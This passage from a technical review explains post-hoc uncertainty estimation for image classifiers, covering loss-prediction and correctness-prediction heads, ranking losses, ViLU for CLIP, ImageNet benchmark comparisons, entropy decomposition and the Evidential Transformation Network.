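Suppose the classifier gives husky a probability of 0.8 and malamute 0.2, but only 60% of the images with these features show huskies. The loss is 0.22 for a husky and 1.61 for a malamute, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 1.61 = 0.78. Of this, 0.67 comes from the ambiguity of the label and 0.11 from the classifier's overconfidence. The head outputs only the total, so a user can't tell how much comes from each source.

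### Origin in active learning

Researchers first used loss prediction for active learning, where a model helps choose which images people label next. *Learning Loss for Active Learning* (Yoo and Kweon, 2019) attached a small module to an 18-layer network and trained both on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. The module used features from four depths of the network to predict the network's loss on each of 10,000 randomly chosen unlabelled images. Yoo and Kweon added the 1,000 images with the highest predicted losses, along with their labels, to the training set and repeated the cycle.

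After the last cycle, the network's accuracy was 91.0% when the loss module chose the new images, compared with 87.6% when they were chosen at random and 90.6% when they were chosen by the entropy of the class probabilities. The loss module therefore added little to what the classifier already provided. It helped more in human pose estimation, where the model locates body joints and has no class probabilities. Its predicted losses there had a correlation of 0.68 with the real losses, compared with 0.45 for an entropy score computed from the model's heatmaps.

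Squared error worked badly in these experiments because the network was still learning. Its losses kept shrinking, and the module mostly followed their overall scale. Yoo and Kweon instead trained the module to predict which of two images had the higher loss, and it eventually ordered 91% of CIFAR-10 test pairs correctly. With a frozen backbone and classifier, the losses do not shrink during training, so squared error does not have this problem.

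### When a head can beat the classifier's own entropy

If a classifier's probabilities are correct, its expected loss equals their entropy, so the entropy already serves as a forecast of the loss. In the husky example, the entropy is 0.50, while the true expected loss is 0.78. The head's forecast is better only because the classifier is overconfident on those images.

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, proved a general version of this for two classes. Their result uses multicalibration, which requires a classifier to be calibrated within many subgroups of the data as well as on average. Let $\alpha$ be the amount by which a head's mean squared error is lower than that of the classifier's own forecast. Then there is a function $c$ of the head's inputs, with values between −1 and 1, for which

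$$\mathbb E\bigl[(y-p)\,c\bigr]\ge\frac{\alpha}{2},$$

where $y$ is the label, 0 or 1, and $p$ is the predicted probability of 1. The function picks out images on which the classifier is systematically wrong. Conversely, a violation of size $\beta$ that affects the loss is enough to build a head with an advantage of at least $\beta^2$.

In their experiments on two tabular datasets, loss predictors had almost no advantage over well-calibrated models such as logistic regression and random forests, but a clear advantage over poorly calibrated ones such as naive Bayes, especially in the subgroups with the worst calibration. Rabanser and Papernot connect the same result to classifiers that may decline to answer. In their account, how close such a classifier comes to ranking its predictions perfectly depends on how well it can predict its own errors.

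If a head predicts the classifier's errors clearly better than the entropy does, the classifier itself could be improved. This may well be the case for a linear classifier on frozen features, since an MLP can use nonlinear combinations of the features that a linear layer can't. A head can also gain from information the classifier lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that adds doctors' notes to an X-ray model. Features from a second backbone could also provide extra information.

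### Keeping the head's gradient out of the backbone

When the backbone, classifier and head train together, the objective for one image is

$$\ell(x)+\bigl(u(\phi(x))-\ell^{\text{det}}(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

The label "det" (detached) means training treats this copy of the loss as a constant. Otherwise, the network could reduce the squared error by changing the loss that the head is supposed to predict. But the gradient of the squared error still reaches the backbone through $\phi(x)$ and changes the features to make the loss easier to predict, which can make them worse for telling classes apart.

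In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof and colleagues observed this conflict when they fine-tuned a ViT-Base on ImageNet-1k. Both the features and the uncertainty estimates got worse as training continued, so joint training had to stop at around epoch 12. Their stop-gradient passes the features to the head unchanged but blocks the head's gradient from reaching the ViT. With it, the head improved until the end of training.

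With a stop-gradient, the backbone and the head don't have to be trained at the same time, so Kirchhof and colleagues could freeze a trained backbone and classifier and fit the head on cached features. The loss can also be computed from the cached features, because the classifier's linear layer converts them into class probabilities.

With a ViT-Large and seven epochs of ImageNet-21k, caching the features cut training time from 18 days to 2 hours and 26 minutes on one V100 GPU. The shorter time excludes computing the features, so caching gives its full benefit only when several heads are trained on the same features.

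The head has two hidden layers of 512 units each and a single output. A final softplus function, $\log(1+e^a)$, keeps the output positive. On a ViT-Base, the head has about 657,000 parameters, less than 1% of the backbone's count.

A drawback is that the head learns from losses on the classifier's own training images. The classifier's losses on new images will usually be higher, so even a head that predicts the training losses perfectly may underestimate the risk.

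### Learning the order of the losses

Kirchhof and colleagues also replaced squared error with a ranking loss. Their reason was that a later user might fine-tune the head for a task whose loss has a different scale, and the mismatch would produce harmful gradients. The ranking loss compares two images and requires the one with the higher classification loss to have the higher uncertainty, by a margin of at least $m=0.1$:

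$$\max\bigl(0,\;m-s\,(u_1-u_2)\bigr),\qquad s=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if }\ell_1>\ell_2,\\-1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This follows the formula of Yoo and Kweon, who used a margin of 1. *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* prints it as $\max(0,\,s\,(u_1-u_2+m))$, which contradicts the description in the text, because minimising it would give the image with the higher loss the lower uncertainty. This is probably a misprint, since the trained heads rank images in the intended order. *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation* (Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which applies the method to satellite images, repeats the formula with the same sign.

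For example, suppose a blurred photograph of a dog has a classification loss of 1.2 and a sharp one has a loss of 0.1, but the head gives them uncertainties of 0.50 and 0.55, which is the wrong order. Here $s=+1$, and the ranking loss is 0.1 − (0.50 − 0.55) = 0.15. Gradient descent raises the blurred photograph's uncertainty and lowers the sharp one's. Once they reach, say, 0.58 and 0.47, the gap exceeds the margin, so the loss is zero and this pair no longer changes the head. With the printed formula, this correct order would have a loss of 0.21, and gradient descent would push the uncertainties back towards the wrong order.

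Ranking also changes what the head learns. Consider two groups of images, each with its own feature vector, and a classifier with two classes:

| | Toss-up images | Overconfident images |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Share of wrong answers | 50% | 20% |
| Loss when right | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Loss when wrong | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| Expected loss | 0.69 | 0.93 |

A head trained with squared error gives the overconfident images higher uncertainty, because their expected loss is higher. But in a random pair with one image from each group, the toss-up image has the higher loss 80% of the time, so a head trained to rank images by loss gives the toss-up images higher uncertainty. The second ranking is better for finding wrong answers, since the classifier gets more of the toss-up images wrong, but worse for finding overconfidence that leads to high loss.

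### Testing the head on classes it has never seen

An ImageNet classifier can't name a car model that isn't one of its classes, so testing a head on new classes requires another definition of an error. For each image in a new dataset, the 2023 benchmark by Kirchhof and colleagues finds the nearest neighbour, the image with the most similar features, and counts an error if the two belong to different classes. Recall@1 is the share of images whose class matches that of their nearest neighbour.

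R-AUROC is the AUROC for predicting when this check fails. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image with a wrong neighbour has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen image with a right one. A score of 1 may be out of reach, because a sharp photograph of a husky can have a wrong neighbour if a blurred malamute ends up next to it in feature space, and the uncertainty estimate for the husky photograph doesn't take that into account.

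The benchmark compared eleven methods trained on ImageNet-1k and tested on images of birds, cars and online shop products. The best average R-AUROC was 0.569, and loss prediction scored 0.568. For comparison, a network trained on labelled examples of the test classes scored 0.68 using the entropy of its predictions.

In the 2024 paper, the changes to the training method raised R-AUROC by 0.021 ± 0.030 on a ViT-Base. The ± gives the distance from the median of five runs to the furthest run, so this gain is within the spread between runs. The stop-gradient helped more clearly by keeping the head from damaging the features. Switching from ImageNet-1k to the larger ImageNet-21k added 0.028 ± 0.014. Some of this gain may come from the backbone instead of the head, because the switch also changed the pretrained backbone.

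Kirchhof and colleagues then tried many changes to the final method, and none clearly helped. The table shows results for some of these changes, again averaged over the birds, cars and products.

| Change | R-AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.608 ± 0.004 |
| One hidden layer of 256 units | 0.611 ± 0.002 |
| Three hidden layers of 1,024 units | 0.606 ± 0.004 |
| Ignoring pairs whose losses differ by less than 0.1 | 0.609 ± 0.005 |
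| Blurring half the training images | 0.609 ± 0.003 |
| Pasting patches between images (CutMix) for half of them | 0.575 ± 0.002 |
| Blending pairs of images (MixUp) for half of them | 0.552 ± 0.009 |
| Plain stochastic gradient descent as the optimiser | 0.614 ± 0.005 |

The result for plain gradient descent could be due to chance, since they tested many variants and plain gradient descent had not consistently beaten the default optimiser in their earlier experiments. Starting with all the head's weights at zero gave exactly 0.500, because such a head outputs the same number for every image and the ranking loss provides no gradient to change that.

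The head scores only slightly higher than the classifier's entropy. Over the twelve unseen datasets in the paper, the head's average R-AUROC is 0.652, compared with 0.648 for the entropy of the 21,000-class classifier. The head did better on seven datasets and worse on five. The theory of Gollakota and colleagues would suggest roughly this result for a reasonably calibrated classifier. The head's practical advantage is that it is smaller than the classifier's last layer, which has 17 million parameters. It also works if the user has discarded that layer and kept only the backbone.

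### Rejecting uncertain images in a search

This head suits image search, which depends on nearest neighbours and needs no classifier. Kirchhof and colleagues tested it on Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, and on the ImageNet-1k validation images. They first rejected the 10% most uncertain images in each class as search queries, then also removed the 10% most uncertain images from the database so that no search could return them.

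| Share of wrong neighbours | Oxford Pets | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.228 | 0.382 |
| Without uncertain queries | 0.196 | 0.343 |
| Also without uncertain database images | 0.163 | 0.307 |

The drop from 0.228 to 0.196 implies that about 52% of the rejected Oxford Pets queries had a wrong neighbour, compared with 23% of all queries. With a perfect ranking, all of the rejected 10% would have had wrong neighbours, and the error would have fallen to 0.142. The head achieved a bit more than a third of that improvement.

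The paper describes the procedure as unsupervised because computing the uncertainties requires no labels. But choosing 10% of each class does require labels. Without them, a user would have to apply a single threshold to the whole collection, which could remove most of a breed that is hard to photograph. The test also doesn't compare the trained head with a simpler score, such as the classifier's entropy, so it doesn't show whether the head is necessary for this improvement.

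### What kind of uncertainty the head measures

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that their head measures mainly aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the image itself. One piece of evidence is that the head tends to give higher uncertainty to images that people find ambiguous. In an earlier study, annotators relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and gave ambiguous ones several labels or none. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (Kirchhof, 2024) reports that people disagree about the class of 29.9% of ImageNet images. The head distinguished ambiguous images from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.701.

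They also blurred images, covered parts of them with grey boxes, zoomed in strongly or added noise. The head's uncertainty rose with the strength of each change, although zooming was the only one of these changes used in its training. This experiment can't separate the aleatoric and epistemic explanations, because such changes should raise both kinds of uncertainty. A blurred image contains less information about its class, but a heavily blurred or noisy image is also unlike most training images. Mucsányi and colleagues use corrupted images as their OOD test for epistemic uncertainty.

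The head's scores distinguished pretraining images from images from unseen datasets about as well as guessing (AUROC 0.503 ± 0.004), and the two sets of scores had similar distributions. If the head measured epistemic uncertainty, images from unseen datasets should have scored higher.

The head is therefore unsuitable for OOD warnings. A threshold that flags the most uncertain 10% of familiar images would also flag roughly 10% of unfamiliar ones. A sharp photograph of an astrolabe could get a low uncertainty even if no training image showed one. OOD warnings require a second estimate that depends on how far the image's features are from those of the training images.

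The result follows from how the head is trained. In principle, the expected loss includes loss due to the classifier's ignorance, which is high for an unknown object. But the head trains only on losses from the pretraining images, so its output on unfamiliar images depends on how the MLP extrapolates. The test datasets consist mostly of ordinary photographs of subjects such as birds, cars and pets, so the result may not carry over to very different images such as X-rays.

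Kirchhof and colleagues consider the insensitivity an advantage. They designed the head for new datasets, where every image is unfamiliar. If unfamiliarity raised all the scores, it could hide the differences between clear and ambiguous images.

### Predicting whether the answer is right

Correctness prediction is a variant for classifiers. According to Mucsányi and colleagues, the head estimates the probability that the predicted class is the true one. An equivalent version outputs the probability $v$ of an error. If $e$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the training loss is

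$$-e\log v-(1-e)\log(1-v).$$

If the classifier is wrong on a fraction $r$ of the images with certain features, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives $v=r$. With enough data, the output is therefore the probability that the classifier is wrong, so 0.2 means that about one in five such answers is wrong.

With this target, a correct answer with a confidence of 0.51 gets the same label as one with 0.99, although their losses differ. The head also needs enough mistakes to learn from. If the classifier is right on 99% of its training images, only one image in a hundred shows an error, whereas a head that predicts the loss can also learn from differences between correct answers. The classifier usually makes more errors on held-out images, but using them to train the head leaves fewer for other purposes.

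*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for correctness prediction on frozen features. It trained heads to detect CLIP's mistakes. A head trained to classify answers as right or wrong had an AUROC of 0.886 on ImageNet-1k and 0.977 on CIFAR-10. With the same inputs, a head trained to predict the loss with squared error had 0.848 and 0.951. The comparison somewhat favours correctness prediction, because the test measures what that head was trained to predict.

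Giving errors a higher weight in training raised the ImageNet score further, to 0.895. The weight depends on how often CLIP is right in each batch:

$$w=\log\left(1+\frac{\text{number of right answers}}{\text{number of wrong answers}}\right).$$

With a fixed weight $w$, the best output for an image with error probability $r$ becomes $v=wr/(wr+1-r)$ instead of $r$. If CLIP is right 90% of the time, $w=\log 10\approx2.30$, and the best output for an image with a 30% chance of an error is about 0.50. To get a probability, a user would have to invert this formula or calibrate the output on separate images.

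### Turning a ranking score into a probability

A ranking head's output has no unit. Adding 5 to every score would leave the ranking loss unchanged, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean a 40% chance of an error. Kirchhof and colleagues accept this because the error rate depends on the task, and they don't know in advance which task a user will apply the head to.

The remedy is to calibrate the scores on a few hundred labelled images from the intended use. One records the score $u$ for each image and whether the classifier was wrong, and then fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, in

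$$P(\text{error})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bu)}} .$$

Suppose the fit gives $a=-3$ and $b=4$. A score of 0.2 then means a 10% chance of an error, and a score of 0.8 means 55%. On a harder task, the fit might give $a=-1$ with the same $b$. A score of 0.2 would then mean a 45% chance. As long as $b$ is positive, calibration keeps the images in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC.

A user who only needs a ranking can skip this step, but it is necessary for a rule such as "accept the answer if the chance of an error is below 5%".

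### Giving the head more than the image

A head that takes only image features as input has a serious weakness with CLIP, because CLIP's users can change the list of classes. Recognising an American Eskimo dog is easy if the other classes are cats and cars, but hard if one of them is the Siberian husky. The image features are the same in both cases, so the head predicts the same error.

ViLU therefore gives the head three vectors: the image embedding, the text embedding of the predicted class, and a weighted average of the text embeddings of all classes. An attention layer computes the weights from the image. The table shows the AUROC for detecting CLIP's mistakes on ImageNet-1k and on CC12M, where CLIP has to pick each image's caption from those in the batch.

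| Uncertainty estimate | ImageNet-1k | CC12M |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own highest probability | 0.808 | 0.888 |
| Head with the image only | 0.787 | 0.740 |
| Head with the image and the predicted text | 0.888 | 0.889 |
| Head with all three vectors | 0.895 | 0.952 |

The image-only head did worse than CLIP's own probability, which requires no training. Most of the improvement on ImageNet came from adding CLIP's predicted class to the head's input. On CC12M, where the alternative captions change with every batch, the head also needed information about them.

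On ImageNet-1k, the full head also beat the 0.815 scored by BayesVLM, the Laplace approximation for CLIP. But the head was trained on labelled examples of CLIP's mistakes on ImageNet, so the two methods did not use the same information. Lafon and colleagues found that 2.5% of the ImageNet training images, about 32,000, were enough for the head to beat CLIP's own probability.

ViLU's advantage was much smaller without labels from the target dataset. When the heads were trained on CC12M and tested on twelve other datasets, the average false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate (lower is better) was 68.6% for ViLU, 70.5% for CLIP's own highest probability and 89.1% for the image-only head. The paper's text says ViLU beat CLIP's probability on all twelve datasets, but its results show ViLU ahead on only eight. On Stanford Cars, ViLU was clearly worse, at 84.1% against 73.4%.

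Other recent methods also give the head more information, or use no head. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (Bramlage and Curio, 2025) fits a second model that takes both the original input and the frozen model's output as input. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains no head. It combines the match between image and text with a measure of how well the image's features fit the distribution for a class. ViLU remains a standard baseline for trained heads on CLIP, and *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) compares against it.

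## How the heads compare at predicting errors, spotting unfamiliar images and matching human disagreement

The best uncertainty estimate for an image classifier depends on the task. On ImageNet, most methods predict errors about as well as the classifier's own softmax confidence, but they differ more at detecting unfamiliar images. Much of the evidence comes from a benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024), which includes both the last-layer Laplace approximation and MLP heads.

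### How the ImageNet benchmark works

The benchmark compares nineteen methods on ImageNet-1k. All use a ResNet-50 that starts from the same pretrained weights, and most train the whole network for another 50 epochs. Temperature scaling and the last-layer Laplace approximation leave an already trained network unchanged. Each method runs with five random seeds.

The two MLP methods, loss prediction and correctness prediction, train the head together with the backbone and classifier. Kirchhof and colleagues found that this kind of joint training can damage the features, so MLP heads may perform better on a frozen backbone than they did in the benchmark.

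An earlier version of the paper ranked eleven methods on ImageNet. The table shows some of these ranks, where 1 is best.

| Method | Backbone | Predicting errors | ECE | Human disagreement | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | Trained | 6 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Last-layer Laplace | Left unchanged | 7 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Loss prediction | Trained with the head | 10 | – | 10 | 8 |
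| Correctness prediction | Trained with the head | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Deep ensemble | Five trained separately | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Left unchanged | 11 | – | 11 | 1 |

Loss prediction and the Mahalanobis distance have no ECE because they don't output probabilities. This version did not yet include temperature scaling. The ranks can exaggerate small differences. The Laplace row warrants particular caution because some Laplace results changed between this version and the published one.

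Two design choices also affect the comparison. First, methods that produce several predictions for an image, such as Laplace and deep ensembles, can turn them into an uncertainty score in many ways, including the entropy of the average prediction and the variance of the logits. Mucsányi and colleagues usually report the best-scoring option for each task, which favours these methods over an MLP head with its single output. Second, they chose the learning rate and weight decay by how well each method predicted errors on validation images, so these settings were not tuned for the other tasks.

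### Predicting errors

Most methods are within 0.014 AUROC of the plain classifier at predicting errors. A gain of 0.014 means that the better method correctly orders about 14 more of every 1,000 random pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. In the earlier version, only Monte Carlo dropout consistently beat the plain classifier.

In the published version, the best AUROC came from two evidential methods, which train the network to output a distribution over class probabilities. But these networks also classified images less accurately, which makes their higher AUROC less useful, and their advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues compared versions with similar accuracy.

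With scores this close, running time may decide which method to use. The table shows the average time for one batch of ImageNet images.

| Method | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|
| Loss prediction | 0.060 |
| Correctness prediction | 0.060 |
| Plain classifier | 0.061 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.077 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.393 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.482 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.118 |

The MLP heads added no measurable time. Laplace took about six times as long as the plain classifier because this implementation sampled weights. Sampling is unnecessary with a linear head, because the Gaussian over its logits can be computed directly.

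In the published version, the ranking is different for calibration, with the last-layer Laplace approximation and temperature scaling well ahead of the plain classifier. Both methods use validation images to fit a setting that controls overall confidence. Temperature scaling is simpler, which is a reason to try it first if calibration on ordinary images is the only goal.

The methods also kept ranking errors well on damaged images. The benchmark uses ImageNet-C, which applies changes such as blur and noise at five levels of severity. At the highest level, accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for predicting errors stayed almost constant. This doesn't make the classifier safe to use on such images. If 75 of 100 answers are wrong, rejecting the 50 most uncertain ones still leaves 25 wrong among the remaining 50, even with a perfect ranking.

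### Detecting corrupted images

The benchmark tests how well each method detects unfamiliar images by mixing ordinary images with corrupted ones of severity two and checking whether the corrupted ones get higher uncertainty. Corruption at this level lowers the classifier's accuracy by 26%. In the earlier version, the plain classifier had an AUROC of 0.674. Monte Carlo dropout, the Mahalanobis distance and shallow ensembles (several heads sharing one backbone) all reached at least 0.728, and Laplace had the lowest score of all the methods.

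The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features $\phi$ are from the average features $\mu_c$ of the nearest class:

$$d(x)=\min_c\;(\phi-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu_c).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features within classes, so directions in which features normally vary a lot contribute less to the distance. The method slightly changes the image to make the distances more informative, then computes them at several layers. It then trains a small classifier to combine the distances from the different layers.

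That last step gave the Mahalanobis distance an advantage in this test, because the small classifier was trained on a mix of ordinary images and images corrupted at severity two. Ensembles did better than the Mahalanobis distance at severity three, and so did the plain classifier at severities four and five, even though stronger corruption should be easier to detect. The Mahalanobis distance therefore came first mainly because its classifier had trained on the kind of image it had to detect.

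Corrupted images are also an imperfect test of epistemic uncertainty, because corruption raises aleatoric uncertainty too and because a corrupted image, such as a blurred husky, still belongs to a class the network knows. A method that detects blur well may miss a sharp photograph of an object outside those classes.

### Matching human disagreement

The benchmark tests estimates of aleatoric uncertainty on ImageNet-ReaL, for which several annotators relabeled the ImageNet validation images. The entropy of an image's labels is zero if all annotators agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two labels, such as husky and malamute. The score is the rank correlation between this entropy and the uncertainty estimate. It is 1 if both put the images in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

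Almost all methods had rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.46. These values look low partly because the annotators agree completely on most images, and no continuous estimate can reproduce all those ties. If a share $t$ of the images is tied at zero and the rest all have different values, the highest possible rank correlation is

$$\sqrt{1-t^3}.$$

According to Kirchhof, people disagree about roughly 30% of ImageNet images. The other 70% are tied at zero disagreement, so $t=0.7$ and the highest possible rank correlation is 0.81. The methods reach about half of this limit, which ties among the ambiguous images would lower further.

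Neither kind of head had an advantage at matching human disagreement. In the earlier version, only deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout matched it better than the plain classifier. The Mahalanobis distance was almost uncorrelated with human disagreement. This distance can be small for an ambiguous photograph because the photograph's features can be close to those of a known class.

### Splitting the entropy into two parts

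Methods that produce several predictions per image offer a way to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Suppose a Laplace approximation gives $M$ sampled probability vectors $p^{(1)},\dots,p^{(M)}$ with average $\bar p$. The entropy $H$ of the average splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr)}_{\text{aleatoric part}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sum_k p^{(m)}_k\log\frac{p^{(m)}_k}{\bar p_k}}_{\text{epistemic part}} .$$

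The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The epistemic part measures how much those predictions disagree, and it is zero if they are identical. It equals the mutual information between the label and the choice of sample.

For example, suppose two samples each give a probability that a photograph shows a husky and not a malamute:

| Husky probabilities from the two samples | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
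|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.693 | 0.663 | 0.030 |
| 0.97 and 0.92 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.006 |

The average prediction is 0.50 in the first three rows, so the total is the same. In the first row, the photograph is ambiguous under both samples, whereas in the second, each sample assigns a fairly high probability to a different breed.

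For this split to be useful, the epistemic part should be high for unfamiliar images and the aleatoric part high for ambiguous ones. On ImageNet, however, images with a high value for one part tended to have a high value for the other. The rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for every method that produces a distribution over predictions, and up to 0.99 for some.

In the earlier version, Laplace was the exception. Its two parts were uncorrelated, but neither measured its intended uncertainty well. This exception does not appear in the published version.

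### Why the two parts rise and fall together

One reason may be that the softmax compresses differences between large logits, as the last two rows of the table show. In both rows, the two samples' logits differ by 1. But when the average logit is 3, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.92, and the epistemic part is about a fifth of what it is when the average logit is 0.

With two classes, a small logit variance $v$ and an average probability $p$, the epistemic part is approximately

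$$\tfrac12\,v\,p(1-p).$$

Like the entropy, the factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p=0.5$ and shrinks to zero as the prediction becomes certain. If $v$ were the same for every image, both parts would therefore rank the images in the same order. The rankings can differ only if $v$ varies enough between images to outweigh the differences in $p(1-p)$. For a last-layer Laplace approximation, this requires some images to have much more unfamiliar features than others.

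Some of the correlation may also be real, since rare objects could be harder for people to identify. To estimate how much is unavoidable, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the estimated aleatoric part with the annotators' disagreement and correlated that with each method's epistemic part. The correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet. They conclude that some correlation is inevitable with this kind of split, but much less than the methods produce.

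The estimate of 0.45 is rough. It could be too high because the epistemic part depends on $p(1-p)$, so it will correlate with human disagreement even if lack of data and ambiguity are unrelated. It could also be too low, since ties and noise in the human labels reduce any correlation with them. Ties alone can limit the correlation to about 0.81, so 0.45 isn't directly comparable with a correlation between two continuous estimates. Still, the gap between 0.45 and the highest values, near 0.99, is too large for ties to explain.

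In another experiment, Mucsányi and colleagues tested the split by training networks on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and averaging both parts over the test images. Epistemic uncertainty should fall with more training data, while the ambiguity of the test images stays the same. The table shows the results for Laplace.

| Share of training data | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.272 | 0.181 |
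| 50% | 0.142 | 0.114 |
| 100% | 0.107 | 0.070 |

Both parts fell by about 61% between the first row and the last. The "aleatoric" part is the average entropy of the sampled predictions, and a network trained on too few photographs of dogs also makes less decisive predictions about clear ones.

The names of the parts also don't reliably show which tasks each is good at. On ImageNet, the aleatoric part was almost always better than the epistemic part at detecting corrupted images, and the epistemic part did notably well at matching human disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues got more distinct estimates by combining two methods: the entropy of the plain classifier for aleatoric uncertainty and the Mahalanobis distance for epistemic uncertainty. Both work with a frozen backbone. The Mahalanobis distance is computed directly from the features, not from the softmax used for the entropy.

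### Results on small datasets may not carry over

The benchmark uses the last-layer KFAC setting recommended in *Laplace Redux*, a 2021 paper by Daxberger and colleagues that helped make the Laplace approximation a common baseline. Much research on uncertainty has relied on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, so Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their experiments on CIFAR-10 and compared the ranking of the methods with their ranking on ImageNet.

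| Task | Rank correlation between the two orders |
|---|---|
| ECE | 0.610 |
| Predicting errors | 0.515 |
| Detecting corrupted images | 0.368 |
| Matching human disagreement | 0.084 |

How well a method matches human disagreement on CIFAR-10 barely predicts how well it does so on ImageNet. Correctness prediction had the highest average score on CIFAR-10, and loss prediction was also among the best, but on ImageNet loss prediction did worse than the plain classifier. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the methods got worse at predicting errors as accuracy fell, but on ImageNet they hardly changed.

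Dataset size is only one possible cause. The CIFAR-10 experiments also used a different network, trained from scratch, and the two sets of human labels came from different procedures. Whichever cause matters most, anyone choosing a head for a large pretrained backbone has good reason to test it on their own images.

Chest X-rays pose a further problem because one image can show several diseases at once. *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Baur, Samek and Ma, 2025) extends this kind of comparison to such images, using the MIMIC-CXR-JPG dataset.

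### The Evidential Transformation Network

Papers on newer methods often use Laplace as a baseline. Chun and colleagues introduced one such method, the Evidential Transformation Network (ETN), in 2026. ETN leaves the backbone and the classifier unchanged and adds a small MLP that takes the last layer's features as input. Like temperature scaling, it rescales the logits, but the scale differs between images. It then turns the rescaled logits into a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities.

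For each image, the MLP outputs the two parameters of a Gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers. ETN draws a scale $a$ from this distribution and computes one Dirichlet parameter per class:

$$\alpha_k=\log\bigl(1+e^{a z_k}\bigr)+b,\qquad p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j\alpha_j}.$$

The number $b$ is learned and shared by all classes. ETN averages the probabilities over 20 draws of $a$. Because $a$ is positive and both steps preserve the order of the logits, the predicted class never changes.

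The sum of the parameters, $\alpha_0=\sum_k\alpha_k$, is a second measure of confidence. A large sum means the Dirichlet distribution is concentrated around its average. Suppose three classes have logits 4, 1 and 0, and $b=1$. With $a=1$, the first class has a probability of 0.56 and $\alpha_0$ is 9.0. With $a=5$, these rise to 0.73 and 28.7. The ordinary softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.94 but has no equivalent of $\alpha_0$.

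To train the MLP, Chun and colleagues define a target Dirichlet distribution for each labelled image, with a parameter of 10,000 for the true class and 1 for every other class. The training loss measures how far ETN's Dirichlet distribution is from this target. An additional penalty keeps the distribution of $a$ close to a chosen prior, which peaks at 5 on ImageNet.

This training doesn't directly teach ETN to recognise a lack of data, because every target is equally concentrated and all the training images are ordinary. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits are largely empirical and that other researchers doubt whether evidential training captures epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

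### ETN's results on ImageNet

Chun and colleagues tested ETN on a pretrained ResNet-50. They fitted ETN and the other methods on 10,000 of the ImageNet validation images (20%) and tested them on the remaining 40,000. The unfamiliar images were photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong (ImageNet-A), drawings (ImageNet-Sketch), and paintings, cartoons and other renditions (ImageNet-R).

In the table, accuracy is in per cent and the other columns are AUROC. "Confidence" is the highest class probability, and "mutual information" is the epistemic part of the entropy.

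| Method and score | Accuracy | Errors | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier, confidence | 46.0 | 0.803 | 0.705 | 0.678 | 0.674 |
| Fine-tuned ensemble, confidence | 27.0 | 0.638 | 0.534 | 0.270 | 0.543 |
| Laplace, confidence | 69.8 | 0.492 | 0.784 | 0.756 | 0.754 |
| Laplace, mutual information | 69.8 | – | 0.836 | 0.813 | 0.800 |
| ETN, confidence | 79.6 | 0.693 | 0.818 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
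| ETN, mutual information | 79.6 | – | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.756 |

ETN has by far the highest accuracy because it keeps the original classifier's predictions. But it doesn't have the highest AUROC for predicting errors, and Laplace with mutual information is better than ETN at detecting all three kinds of unfamiliar image.

Chun and colleagues base their main conclusions on a different score, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), with correct answers as the positive cases. ETN scores 88.0% and the fine-tuned classifier 79.0%. However, a random ranking has an expected AUPR equal to the classifier's accuracy. ETN is therefore 8 percentage points above a random ranking, and the fine-tuned classifier is 33 points above one. Much of ETN's lead in AUPR comes from having a more accurate classifier. (AUROC doesn't fully solve this problem either, because the two classifiers make different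 mistakes, and those of a poor classifier may be easier to detect.)

A fairer comparison would use the original pretrained classifier, which has the same accuracy as ETN. The table instead includes a version whose accuracy fell from 79.6% to 46.0% after fine-tuning on the 10,000 images. The closest substitute is an experiment with static scaling, which uses the same scale for every image. Static scaling had a slightly higher AUPR than ETN when answers were ranked by confidence, but its score for detecting unfamiliar images by mutual information was about 21.5% lower.

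### A weak Laplace baseline

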